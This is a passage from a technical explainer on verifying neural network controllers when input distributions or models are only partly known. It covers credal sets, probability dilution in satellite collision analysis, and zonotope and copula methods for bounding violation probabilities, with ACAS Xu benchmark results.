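# Verifying neural network safety when the input distribution or the model is only partly known

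## What does it mean to verify a neural network when probabilities are uncertain?

A neural network controller maps sensor readings or estimated states to control commands, for instance a camera image to a steering angle. Its behaviour is learned in training, and nobody can tell from its parameters alone what it will do in a situation that was never tested. Neural network verification is the attempt to establish, by proof or statistical evidence, that such a network meets a stated requirement. This is harder when the requirement concerns the probability of an accident and engineers know only roughly how probable different inputs are, or how the rest of the machine behaves.

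The network usually matters as part of a larger system. Its command moves the car, which changes the road ahead and so the next image the network receives. This is a closed loop, in which the controller and the physical system act on each other over time. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write it as x_{t+1} = f(x_t, π(x_t)), where x_t is the state at time step t (position, speed, heading), π is the controller, and f is the dynamics, the rule that turns a state and a command into the next state.

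A safety specification lists states that the system must never reach, such as any position more than a metre outside the lane. Engineers often also want stability, meaning that the system settles at a target state. They can show this with a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and smaller after every step. Engineers can verify many requirements of both kinds by showing that some expression F(x), built from the controller and the dynamics, stays positive for every state x in a region.

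### Proof and sampling

Formal verification covers all inputs in a set. Even a small box of states contains infinitely many, so a verifier such as alpha-beta-CROWN, the tool in the tutorial by Li and colleagues, computes bounds instead of testing inputs one at a time. It bounds each non-linear piece of F above and below with straight lines, then combines these lines through the whole computation to get a linear lower bound on F over the box. If the minimum of this bound is positive, F is positive throughout the box. If not, the tool splits the box into smaller ones, where the lines fit more tightly, and tries again.

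A toy function from the tutorial, f(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) + 3, illustrates this. (ReLU, a standard building block of networks, replaces negative numbers with zero.) Suppose the requirement is f(x) > 2.5 for all x between 0 and 1. One linear lower bound on ReLU(z) is z itself, which gives f(x) ≥ 2x + 2. At x = 0 this bound is only 2, which is too low to prove the requirement, although the true minimum of f is 3. If we split the interval at 0.5, ReLU is exactly linear on each half, and the lower bound rises to 3 on both, which proves the requirement.

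A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as true of the mathematical object it analyses. The loose first bound in the example required an extra step, but it could not have produced a wrong "verified" result. A verifier is complete if, with enough time and memory, it can prove or find a counterexample to every property in its scope. In practice time runs out, so alpha-beta-CROWN can return "unknown" as well as "verified" or "falsified". In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues note that current verifiers do not scale to state-of-the-art networks with billions of parameters. They also found that complete verification required too much computation to give dependable results on some much smaller networks that classify photographs and traffic signs.

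Statistical verification samples inputs or whole runs and uses the observed failures to infer how likely failure is. Suppose n independent runs pass without a violation. If the true failure probability is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^n. Ruling out every p that makes this probability smaller than a small β leaves p ≤ 1 − β^(1/n). With 3,000 clean runs and β = 0.05, the bound is about one failure in a thousand runs. The method only requires being able to run the network and the car, without equations for either, and the bound does not depend on the network's size. However, the bound can be wrong with probability β, and it applies only to the distribution from which the test runs were drawn.

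Some work combines proof with statistics. Bosman and colleagues prove how large a disturbance a classifier tolerates for each picture in a test set, then study how those values are distributed. For 11 of 12 networks that classify handwritten digits, the values fitted a log-normal distribution. The proofs cover only the pictures in the test set, so any claim about other pictures is an inference from that sample.

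### Sets of distributions

Quantitative verification computes bounds on the probability of a violation from a description of how the inputs vary. Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot (2026) object in *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification* that many existing approaches rely on sampling and so give no guaranteed bounds. This is fair if "guaranteed" means that the error probability β must be zero. Their more fundamental objection is that engineers seldom know the input distribution precisely, and starting from a single precise distribution hides this uncertainty.

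This problem involves two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the world, such as whether the sun is low when a car rounds a bend. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge. For example, the frequency of low sun at that bend is fixed, but it may not have been measured well. More data reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

A credal set is a set of probability distributions, any of which might be the true one. It separates randomness, which each distribution describes, from ignorance, which the size of the set reflects. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. For a continuous quantity such as brightness, a common way to write down a credal set is the p-box, a pair of cumulative distribution functions that bound the true one from below and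 above.

Take a camera that meets one of three conditions, with invented numbers for how often each occurs and how often the controller then fails:

| Condition | Stated probability | Attainable range | Failure rate | Worst distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.55 to 0.80 | 0.1% | 0.55 |
| Dim | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 1% | 0.30 |
| Glare | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 20% | 0.15 |

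Because the probabilities must add up to one, the intervals constrain each other. Dim and glare together can reach at most 0.45, so clear cannot fall below 0.55, even if its stated interval goes lower. Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues apply this rule generally. They raise each lower limit to one minus the sum of the other upper limits if that is higher, and cut each upper limit to one minus the sum of the other lower limits if that is lower.

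The event "not clear" has lower probability 0.20 and upper probability 0.45. The lower probabilities of "clear" and "not clear" add up to 0.75, whereas in an ordinary distribution the probabilities of the two events would add up to 1. The evidence is not enough to assign the remaining 0.25 to either event.

The overall failure probability is lowest, at 1.23%, when clear conditions are as common as possible and glare is as rare as possible. It is highest, at 3.36%, under the distribution in the last column. An engineer who made the plausible guess of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 would compute 2.27% and pass the controller against a limit of 3%, even though some distributions in the credal set give a failure probability above that limit.

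### The form of the guarantee

Besides the input distribution, engineers may only partly know the dynamics and the sensors, such as the grip of the tyres, the delay in the brakes, and how the car's true position relates to its camera image. In the framework of Li and colleagues, f may itself be a neural network fitted to data. A proof then applies to the fitted network and doesn't cover the difference between that network and the car. The controller running on hardware can also differ from the one verified, because verification assumes exact real-number arithmetic and a chip rounds its results.

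For whichever of these a method treats as uncertain, the guarantees have a common form. Write K for the credal set, with one distribution over whole runs of the system for each combination of input distribution and model that engineers cannot rule out. Then:

P(violation) ≤ δ for every P in K, with confidence 1 − β where data helped to build K.

A bound that holds for every distribution P in K covers the worst case in K, not just the average, and requires no assumption about which distributions are more likely. It guarantees nothing if the true distribution lies outside K. Proof over all inputs is the extreme case, in which K contains every distribution on a box of inputs, including those that put all their weight on a single point. The worst-case probability of violation is then 1 if any input in the box violates the specification and 0 otherwise. A test campaign, by contrast, supports a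 claim about only one distribution.

The bound "P(violation) ≤ δ" refers to future use, and δ needs a unit. If δ is 0.001 per trip, the chance of at least one violation in a thousand independent trips can be as high as 63%.

"With confidence 1 − β" means that if engineers collected fresh data and rebuilt the set K many times, at least a fraction 1 − β of those sets would contain the true distribution. Any particular set either contains it or does not. β and δ measure different things, so a tiny β cannot make up for a large δ. The probability of a violation on the next run, averaged over possible datasets, can be as high as roughly δ + β. The confidence also depends on assumptions about how the data arose, typically that they are independent draws from the conditions of later use, and β does not account for the possibility that those assumptions are wrong.

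### Why one plausible distribution can mislead

Caution is still needed if we pick the best-supported distribution, spread it out to reflect our ignorance, and compute one probability. Satellite operators did this for years, and *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017; published in a journal in 2019) explains what goes wrong.

When two satellites are due to pass close to each other, operators use tracking data to estimate the distance D between them at closest approach. They describe the error in that estimate by a normal distribution with standard deviation S. The computed collision probability is the share of the distribution that falls inside a circle whose radius R is the combined size of the two objects. If D = 5R and tracking is good (S = 1.6R), the collision probability is about 0.2%. It rises to about 1.5% at S = 3.5R, as one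 would expect with poorer data. But it falls to 0.12% at S = 20R and 0.002% at S = 160R, because the distribution is spread so widely that hardly any of it lies inside the circle. The satellites then look safer because the data are worse, an effect called probability dilution.

The arithmetic is correct, and it would even be appropriate if the spread were aleatoric. Balch and colleagues imagine two satellites that are certain to collide until one fires a badly controlled thruster in a random direction. A stronger and more erratic push makes a miss more likely. Bad tracking data affect only the estimate of the satellites' paths, not whether they are on a collision course.

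When the uncertainty S is ten times R, the computed probability of safety is at least 99.5% regardless of the tracking data, even if the best estimate is a head-on collision. Uncertainties this large are typical in this work.

A very low alarm threshold helps only up to a point. NASA's collision-risk team at the time treated anything above 4.4 in 10,000 as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculated that this threshold flags 91.2% of head-on collisions at S = 10R, 64.8% at S = 20R, and none once S exceeds about 34R. In *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction* (2025), Carpenter, Davison and colleagues simulated 10,000 predictions for a pair of objects with a true miss distance of zero, an error of 100 metres in each direction and a combined radius of 10 metres. The computed probability fell below the common threshold of 1 in 10,000 in 2% of the predictions, so an operator who took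 that threshold as the chance of missing a collision would underestimate that chance by a factor of 200.

Balch and colleagues attribute the problem to additivity, the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its negation sum to one. With poor data, an analyst should have little belief in either "collision" or "no collision". A single probability distribution can't represent this, because lowering the probability of one raises the probability of the other. Their false confidence theorem extends the point, under mild conditions, to any method that turns data into an ordinary probability density over an unknown quantity. For any true value, and for any degree of belief and any frequency below 100%, there is a false claim to which the method assigns at least that much belief at least that often.

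The proof uses a neighbourhood around the true value that is so small that the density, which is bounded, almost never gives it more than a small probability. The claim that the value lies outside this neighbourhood is false, but it almost always receives nearly all the belief.

The false confidence theorem also affects claims people care about, not only claims about a tiny neighbourhood of an unknown value. Martin (2024), in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, concedes that the existence of affected claims is in a sense obvious, and that statisticians have largely been unconcerned for that reason. But he shows that if the true value sits on the boundary of a suitably curved region, such as a disc, belief in the false claim that it lies outside is systematically too high. "No collision" is a claim of this kind. In one of his examples, the computed probability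 of a false claim never drops below 0.6, whatever the data. Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, found that the more extreme cases arise when an analyst reduces several unknowns to one non-linear function of them, such as a distance calculated from two coordinates. The theorem does not invalidate every calculation with a single distribution, but unsafe regions in control problems are often curved in this way, and quantities such as the distance to an obstacle are non-linear in the state.

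In a published reply, *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020) agree that Bayesian methods have this problem but recommend a different solution. They propose confidence distributions, which look like ordinary distributions over the unknown but have error rates that hold over repeated data sets. They tried both methods on two satellites that barely collide. As the noise grew, the Bayesian calculation gave ever higher probabilities of a miss, while the confidence distribution wrongly put a miss above 95% in only 5% of data sets. Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021), in *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!*, answered that this protection extends only to one-sided claims such as "the distance is below R". With a true distance of 2, the same confidence distribution tends to give high confidence to the false claim that the distance is either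 below 1.5 or above 2.5. They grant that the collision question is one-sided, so confidence distributions do work for satellites.

Balch and colleagues propose using a confidence region, which contains the true value in a fraction 1 − α of repetitions. A claim receives confidence 1 − α only if it is true throughout the region, so a false claim receives that confidence at most a fraction α of the time. For satellites, the rule is to manoeuvre whenever the two error ellipsoids come within the satellites' combined size of each other. With ellipsoids of four standard deviations, this caps the long-run collision rate at 0.227%, even if the errors in the two sets of tracking data depend on each other in an unknown way. Balch and colleagues also warn that giving up additivity is necessary but not sufficient. The warning applies to credal sets too, because a set of distributions only slightly wider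 than a single distribution can mislead almost as badly.

Practitioners objected to the number of avoidance actions the ellipse rule would require. In *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, written for NASA's collision-risk programme, Hejduk, Snow and Newman agree that a low probability from poor data does not show that a satellite is safe. They compare it to knowing only that two cars are somewhere in a large car park, so they are probably not side by side, but nobody has looked. However, on about 11,000 close approaches from 2017 and 2018, a simplified version of the ellipse rule would have required 335 avoidance actions one day ahead, against 33 under the usual threshold. In *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, Hejduk and Snow (2024) counted roughly one case per spacecraft per year, at altitudes of 600 to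 800 kilometres, in which dilution could have changed the decision, whereas ellipses of three standard deviations would have flagged 75 to 90. They also point out that some 92% of the objects large enough to disable a satellite in low orbit are too small to track, so operators already accept most of the risk.

That argument is about practical burden and does not answer the criticism of the single probability. In the 2025 paper, Carpenter and colleagues, including Hejduk, accept the criticism and look for a less burdensome remedy in tests and confidence intervals for the miss distance itself. In the camera example, the same burden appears as the gap between 2.27% and 3.36%. If glare is as rare as the engineer guessed, using the credal set means rejecting a controller that met its limit.

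## How are probability bounds computed through a network when its input distribution is only partly known?

The probability of a violation depends on which inputs make the network violate its requirement and how probable those inputs are. Most tools assume that engineers know the input distribution exactly. *BaB-prob* (2025) defines the problem these tools solve as deciding whether P(f(X) > 0) ≥ η, given a network f, a random input X with a known distribution and a threshold η. A positive output means that the requirement holds. Methods for credal sets, which are sets of possible distributions, developed from these tools and reuse most of their techniques.

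### Bounds for one exact distribution

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) describes an algorithm that divides the input space into boxes. It starts with one box covering the whole space and the trivial bounds 0 and 1 on the probability that the requirement holds. In each round, it picks the boxes with the most probability and bounds the network's output on each with CROWN, the linear bounding method behind alpha-beta-CROWN. It adds a box's probability to the lower bound if the requirement holds throughout the box, and subtracts it from the upper bound if the requirement fails throughout. It then splits every undecided box in two and repeats.

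Suppose after some rounds the boxes proved safe hold 0.97 of the probability and the boxes proved unsafe hold 0.01. The violation probability then lies between 0.01 and 0.03. The remaining 0.02 is in boxes that contain both safe and unsafe inputs, or that CROWN cannot yet classify.

These bounds are valid whenever the algorithm stops, so the method is sound. Boetius and colleagues also prove that the two bounds converge if no probability lies exactly on the boundary. However, the convergence proof does not cover the splitting rule that performed best in their tests, and they do not account for rounding errors. The method also needs a formula for the probability of a box. Many distributions have one, and adding a linear layer in front of the network handles correlated normal inputs.

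The usual benchmark is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft that consists of 45 small networks. Each network takes five inputs (the distance, direction and heading of another aircraft, and the speeds of both) and scores five advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. On one ACAS Xu robustness study, the method of Boetius and colleagues took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for SpaceScanner, an earlier tool. The general problem is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all solutions of a logical formula, so a method that is fast on every network is unlikely.

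Halving boxes without considering where the boundary lies wastes effort. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, first run the network on sample points from a box and keep mainly those whose outputs are close to the safety limit. They then fit a regression tree to these points. The tree divides the box through a series of cuts such as "x₁ below 0.3", and the pieces become the new boxes. They call these probabilistic hulls because the boxes line up with the axes of the normal distribution assumed for the input. CROWN then checks each hull as before.

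On nine ACAS Xu networks, the final gap between the lower and upper bounds was between 0.015 and 0.076, after 47 to 386 seconds. A baseline that always halved the longest side of the input region exceeded the two-hour limit on all nine. This baseline is cruder than the full method of Boetius and colleagues, which estimates which cut will help most, so the comparison does not show whether the tested method is faster than theirs. A rocket-landing controller with nine inputs was harder, and for one network and property the final gap was 0.65, too wide to be of much use to an engineer.

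ProbStar, a tool that Tran and colleagues published in 2023, divides the input space differently. A ReLU network is linear on any region where each ReLU stays either on or off. ProbStar represents each such region as a polytope called a star, follows the stars through the network one at a time, and assigns each its probability under a normal distribution. It can drop stars below a chosen probability, which saves time and turns the answer into an interval. Its weak point is that it estimates these probabilities numerically, because the probability of an irregular polytope has no simple formula. *A Zonotopic Dempster-Shafer Approach to the Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks* (Goubault and Putot, 2024) presents guaranteed bounds as its main advantage over ProbStar.

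*Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues, 2025) bounds the output's whole cumulative distribution function, and so the probability that the output stays below any given limit. It handles activation functions other than ReLU, such as tanh, by enclosing the network between ReLU networks. The bounds form a p-box whose width comes only from the computation and shrinks towards zero as the resolution rises. A p-box on the input represents what engineers do not know about the input, so more computing does not narrow it.

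In the box-based methods, the verdict on each box depends only on the network. The tool uses the distribution only to add up the boxes' probabilities and to decide which box to split next. When the distribution is uncertain, the adding-up step has to change.

### Intervals that carry probability

A p-box with lower curve F_low and upper curve F_up contains every distribution of a quantity X for which F_low(x) ≤ P(X ≤ x) ≤ F_up(x) at all x. For example, if a sensor error is normal with standard deviation 1 and an unknown mean between 0 and 1, F_up is the curve for mean 0 and F_low is the curve for mean 1. This p-box also contains many non-normal distributions, including some with sudden jumps, so the bounds it yields can be wider than necessary given what the engineers know.

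For computation, a Dempster–Shafer structure replaces the two curves with a finite list of intervals, each carrying a share of the probability called its mass. The masses add up to one, and each can be distributed in any way within its interval. Cutting the probability scale into ten slices of 0.1 turns the sensor's p-box into ten intervals. For example, the slice from 0.5 to 0.6 becomes the interval from 0, where F_up reaches 0.5, to about 1.25, where F_low reaches 0.6.

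The lower probability of an event is then the total mass of the intervals that lie wholly inside it, since that mass is in the event however it is spread within each interval. The upper probability is the total mass of the intervals that overlap the event.

A single neuron can show how probability bounds propagate. Let y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with the requirement that y ≤ 2. The input x₁ lies between −2 and 2, with probability 0.5 on each side of zero, and x₂ lies between −1 and 1, also with probability 0.5 on each side. How the probability is spread within each half is unknown. If the two inputs are independent, each of the four combinations of halves has probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

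| x₁ | x₂ | Mass | x₁ − x₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to 0 | −1 to 0 | 0.25 | −2 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| −2 to 0 | 0 to 1 | 0.25 | −3 to 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 2 | −1 to 0 | 0.25 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 |
| 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0.25 | −1 to 2 | 0 to 2 |

In the affine step, the smallest value of x₁ − x₂ is the smallest x₁ minus the largest x₂, and the largest value is the largest x₁ minus the smallest x₂. ReLU then replaces any negative endpoint with zero. Three of the four resulting intervals lie entirely within y ≤ 2, and all four overlap it, so the requirement has lower probability 0.75 and upper probability 1.

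Both limits are attainable. If x₁ always equals 2 when positive and x₂ always equals −1 when negative, y reaches 3 in a quarter of cases. If both inputs are uniform over their ranges, the probability is 0.9375, and an analyst who assumed uniformity would report only this figure.

### Zonotopes

Interval arithmetic becomes less accurate once neurons share inputs. Goubault and Putot's toy network has the neuron above, a second neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂), and an output that adds the two. In the last row of the table, the first neuron lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 3, so interval arithmetic puts their sum between 0 and 5. The true maximum is 4, because the first neuron reaches 2 only if x₂ is 0 and the second reaches 3 only if x₂ is 1. Interval arithmetic doesn't track this dependence, and the error grows from layer to layer.

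A zonotope keeps the connection. It describes each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared symbols that range from −1 to 1. In the same row, x₁ = 1 + e₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5e₂. The affine step is exact:

x₁ − x₂ = 0.5 + e₁ − 0.5e₂
x₁ + x₂ = 1.5 + e₁ + 0.5e₂

The second quantity is never negative, so ReLU leaves it alone. The first ranges from −1 to 2, and ReLU bends at zero. The method encloses the bend in a sloping band, between ⅔z and ⅔z + ⅔ for an input z, and a new symbol e₃ records the position within the band. Adding the two neurons gives

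13/6 + (5/3)e₁ + (1/6)e₂ + (1/3)e₃,

which ranges from 0 to about 4.33. The enclosure is still slightly loose, but the excess has fallen from 1 to a third.

Goubault and Putot build one zonotope for every combination of input intervals, multiply the input masses to get its mass, and push each zonotope through the network separately. At the end, they add up the mass of the zonotopes that lie inside the event for the lower probability, and of those that overlap it for the upper. For the event that the toy network's output is at least 2, the true probability under uniform inputs is 0.25. Their results show the difference that zonotopes make as the input intervals become finer:

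| Intervals per input | Plain intervals | Zonotopes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 10 | 0 to 0.7 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| 100 | 0.05 to 0.52 | 0.25 to 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.062 to 0.502 | 0.25 to 0.251 |

The plain intervals stop improving because dividing the inputs more finely does not restore the lost connection between neurons. At 1,000 intervals per input, the zonotopes took 3 seconds and the plain intervals 2.4, so the extra accuracy adds little time here. However, the number of zonotopes is the product of the numbers of intervals on all the inputs. For the main ACAS Xu test, Goubault and Putot used 5, 80, 50, 6 and 5 intervals, which makes 600,000 zonotopes.

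### Results on ACAS Xu and a rocket lander

Property 2 of ACAS Xu forbids "clear of conflict" from getting the highest of the five scores for inputs in a certain range. Goubault and Putot bounded the probability of a violation on nine networks and compared their results with the published ProbStar figures. Four of the nine are shown here, with run times in seconds:

| Network | Zonotopes | Time | ProbStar, small stars dropped | Time | ProbStar, all stars kept | Time |
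|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-6 | 0 to 0.020 | 46 | 0.000003 to 0.053 | 207 | 0.000019 | 1,424 |
| 2-2 | 0.004 to 0.081 | 48 | 0.020 to 0.094 | 299 | 0.035 | 2,103 |
| 3-7 | 0.00006 to 0.136 | 44 | 0.002 to 0.075 | 331 | 0.004 | 2,598 |
| 5-3 | 0 to 0.039 | 40 | 0.000000002 to 0.033 | 140 | 0.000000002 | 419 |

The zonotopic method was three to ten times faster than ProbStar's quicker mode across the nine networks. The real speed difference is probably larger, because the ProbStar times come from a somewhat stronger computer. The zonotopic method's upper bound was lower on some networks, such as 1-6, and higher on others, such as 3-7. These figures are not directly comparable with the hull results above, because Li, Chen and colleagues describe the forbidden outcome of property 2 as the lowest score.

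On the rocket-landing controllers, the zonotopic method was faster than ProbStar and gave tighter upper bounds. For the first property of one network, it bounded the probability between 0 and 0.034 in 78 seconds, while ProbStar's quicker mode took 1,159 seconds to give an upper bound of 0.067.

The upper bounds are still probably far above the true probabilities. On network 1-6, the guaranteed upper bound is 2%, about a thousand times ProbStar's estimate. This bound could not prove a safety requirement of at most one violation in a thousand, even if the network easily met it. A procedure that chose the intervals automatically reached a similar upper bound of 2.8% in 112 seconds.

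ProbStar's single-number estimates have no guarantee and can vary between runs. When Goubault and Putot reran its all-stars mode on network 1-6, they got 0.0000156, 0.0000068 and 0.0000072 with eight, four and one processor cores. Properties 3 and 4 are a sharper check because they hold for every input in the tested range. The zonotopic method returned a probability of exactly 1 in a quarter of a second or less. ProbStar's all-stars mode gave 0.977 on one network and 0.989 on the other, while its quicker mode gave 0.9801 to 0.9804 and 0.9796 to 0.98. The shortfall from 1 may partly reflect how ProbStar treats the tails of the normal distribution, but that would not explain why the two modes give conflicting results on the same network.

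These benchmarks provide little evidence about partly known distributions. To allow a comparison with ProbStar, Goubault and Putot gave every input an exact normal distribution truncated to its range and assumed that the inputs were independent. The width of their intervals on ACAS Xu therefore comes only from approximation, and a p-box that represented real uncertainty about the distribution would widen them further. The results also cover only a single advisory at one moment, not the closed loop in which each advisory changes the next input.

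### When sampling preserves soundness

A tool that infers a probability from random samples gives a bound that holds only with a preset confidence, as in a test campaign. Boetius and colleagues call such verifiers "probably sound". One example is ε-ProVe, which computes an upper limit on the violation rate of ACAS Xu networks. The hull method uses samples only to choose where to cut and relies on CROWN for the verdict, so unlucky samples make it slower but don't invalidate the bound.

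*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation* (Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot, 2026) replaces zonotopes with samples, because sets that enclose all possible outputs make the bounds too wide. The paper shows how to sample from a p-box without losing information, runs the samples through the network, and proves that the outputs represent the true uncertainty to within a stated error if the samples cover the p-box densely enough.

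Such a proof is possible because a ReLU network has a maximum slope. If every input lies within a distance r of some sample, and the output never changes by more than L per unit of input, then every output lies within L × r of a sampled output. Adding this margin to the result gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on a confidence level. Without the margin, the samples cover only some of the distributions in the p-box and may miss the worst one. Dense coverings also need many more samples as inputs are added, since ten points along each of five inputs already make 100,000.

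Chwiałkowski and colleagues applied the method to ACAS Xu, both as a standalone verifier and as a partial check on how loose the zonotopic bounds are. Sampled outputs are values the network actually produces, so a zonotopic bound close to them is nearly tight. A large gap suggests that much of the width is approximation error.

### Why dependence matters

Multiplying masses is valid only if the inputs are independent, and often they are not. Suppose two sensors each exceed an error limit with probability 0.05. If their errors are independent, both exceed it with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. If nobody knows how the errors are related, the probability can be anything from 0 to 0.05. It is 0 if one sensor is always accurate when the other fails, and 0.05 if they always fail together, as two cameras might when low sun blinds them both. A designer who relies on the second sensor as a backup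 and assumes independence could therefore underestimate the risk of both failing by a factor of twenty.

The general limits, named after Fréchet, are

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)).

Some events are less sensitive than others to dependence between the sensors. The probability that at least one sensor exceeds its limit is 0.0975 if the sensors are independent and between 0.05 and 0.10 if they are not, so assuming independence here gives nearly the worst case.

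In the one-neuron example, only a positive x₁ combined with a negative x₂ could violate the requirement, and that combination had mass 0.25. If the dependence between the inputs is unknown, its mass can reach 0.5, because x₂ might be negative exactly when x₁ is positive. The lower probability of meeting the requirement therefore drops from 0.75 to 0.5. Similarly, in Goubault and Putot's toy network with normal inputs and plain intervals, the upper probability that the output is at least 2 rose from 0.2 for independent inputs to 0.59 when the dependence was unknown.

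A copula is a function that describes the dependence between quantities separately from the distribution of each one. Sklar's theorem states that any joint distribution can be written as

P(X₁ ≤ x₁ and X₂ ≤ x₂) = C(F₁(x₁), F₂(x₂)),

where F₁ and F₂ are the cumulative distribution functions of the two quantities and C is the copula. Independence corresponds to C(u, v) = uv. To find the mass of a rectangle, add the values of C at its upper-right and lower-left corners and subtract the values at the other two. For the two sensors, the rectangle runs from 0.95 to 1 on both axes, and its mass is 1 − 0.95 − 0.95 + C(0.95, 0.95). Independence makes the last term 0.9025 and the mass 0.0025. Across all copulas the last term lies between 0.90 and 0.95, which gives the range from 0 to 0.05 again.

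Researchers had already used copulas to verify physical systems. In *Verified propagation of imprecise probabilities in non-linear ODEs*, Gray, Forets and colleagues (2024) propagate p-boxes through differential equations, using copulas to model the dependence between the initial values, and obtain intervals for the probability of failure.

Dependence between hidden neurons must also be tracked, even if the inputs are independent, because the neurons are computed from the same inputs. In the seminar slides *Probabilistic verification of neural networks*, Goubault, Putot and Pifarré-Esquerda add a copula to plain intervals for this reason. Each input may have a p-box, but the copula between the inputs must be known exactly. On the toy network with 1,000 intervals per uniform input, tracking the dependence narrowed the bounds from 0.062–0.502 to 0.248–0.252, almost as tight as the zonotope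 bounds. The computation took 3.4 seconds instead of 1.6.

With few intervals, the copula method can give looser bounds than the plain method. For normal inputs cut into ten intervals, the plain method gave bounds of 0 to 0.27 and the copula method 0 to 0.98, although with 1,000 intervals the copula method was again much tighter. Goubault and colleagues attribute the remaining width to interval arithmetic, which still loses accuracy with depth, and to a very conservative treatment of ReLU. The copula method handles sigmoid and similar activation functions more naturally than the zonotopic method does. Goubault's team ran it on sigmoid networks of one to eight layers trained to imitate the braking rules of European trains.

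### Interval masses and imprecise copulas

The June 2026 method of Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues does not require a known copula, so the masses themselves become uncertain. In the one-neuron example with unknown dependence, each of the four combinations can have any mass from 0 to 0.5, as long as the four masses add up to 1. An interval belief structure represents this uncertainty as a list of intervals, each with a lower and an upper limit on its mass. An ordinary Dempster–Shafer structure is the special case in which the two limits are equal.

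An imprecise copula bounds the dependence too. It is a pair of functions, Q_low and Q_up, with the true copula between them. The two functions need not be copulas and can assign negative mass to some rectangles. An earlier definition allowed pairs with no copula between them, which would make the credal set empty and any guarantee about it worthless. Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues use a stricter definition that rules this out.

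The affine step forms every combination of the input intervals, as in the table above, and bounds the mass of each. The upper limit uses the largest rectangle that the uncertain masses allow, with Q_up at the corners that count positively and Q_low at those that count negatively. The lower limit uses the smallest rectangle and swaps the two functions. Without any information on dependence, the combination of a positive x₁ and a negative x₂ gets the correct limits of 0 and 0.5. The rule that makes probability intervals consistent with a total of one then tightens the limits on the masses where possible.

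Computing the next layer's bounds also requires knowing how the new neurons depend on each other, so the method records which input combination produced which interval of each neuron. To bound the probability that several neurons all lie at or below given positions in their lists, it gathers every input combination whose intervals are all at or below those positions. The lower limit is either the sum of these combinations' lower masses or one minus the sum of the upper masses of all other combinations, whichever is larger. The upper limit is either the sum of their upper masses or one minus the sum of the lower masses of all other combinations, whichever is smaller. These limits form the imprecise copula for the next step.

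Activation functions that always increase, such as the sigmoid, change only the endpoints of the intervals. ReLU is harder to handle because it sends every negative value to zero, which creates a lump of probability there. The copula is not unique below this lump, and the lump's exact size is unknown because the interval masses are uncertain. The method therefore merges all intervals that start at or below zero into one. The merged interval runs from zero to the largest of their upper endpoints, and its mass lies between the lower and upper probability that the neuron's input is at most zero. Intervals that are wholly positive stay the same.

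This merging keeps the method sound but can discard a lot of information. In the one-neuron example, all four intervals for x₁ − x₂ start at or below zero, so they merge into a single interval from 0 to 3 that holds all the probability. The bounds on the probability that y ≤ 2 then widen to 0 and 1, which are useless. Finer input intervals would reduce the loss because some of the intervals for x₁ − x₂ would be wholly positive. Merging is unnecessary if the neuron is the last one and no later step needs the copula.

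At the output, one more affine step reduces a linear safety property to the condition that a single quantity is at most zero. The final result is a lower and an upper bound on the probability of that condition, valid for every input distribution and form of dependence within the stated limits. The copula also gives bounds on the probability that several linear conditions hold at once.

The computation required grows exponentially with the number of neurons in a layer, and the number of intervals grows exponentially with every affine step. With ten intervals on each of the five ACAS Xu inputs, every neuron in the first layer has 100,000 intervals before any merging. The layer has 50 neurons, so a full grid for their copula would have 10²⁵⁰ cells. Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues expect to need further merging to keep the computation manageable, but each merge widens the bounds. Their paper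 contains no implementation or benchmark results. Proofs support the method's soundness, but how tight its bounds would be on a real controller is unknown.

For networks with few inputs, unknown dependence between the inputs could be handled with less computation. The zonotopic method determines which combinations of input intervals can lead to a violation, and it uses independence only to give each combination its mass. One could instead find the masses, consistent with what is known about each input, that maximise the total probability of the combinations that can lead to a violation. This is a linear programme, with 600,000 variables for the ACAS Xu test. In the one-neuron example, it gives the same worst case of 0.5. Partial knowledge of the dependence would enter as extra constraints. Goubault and Putot leave dependent inputs to future work.

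## What can be proved from a known mean and covariance alone?

Propagating p-boxes becomes expensive when the inputs depend on each other in an unknown way. A mean and a covariance matrix are a much cheaper description. The covariance matrix lists the variance of each input and, for each pair of inputs, how strongly the two tend to rise and fall together. For the five inputs of ACAS Xu, this makes 5 means and 15 variances and covariances. The credal set then contains every distribution with those values:

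K(μ, Σ) = {P : x has mean μ and covariance Σ under P}.

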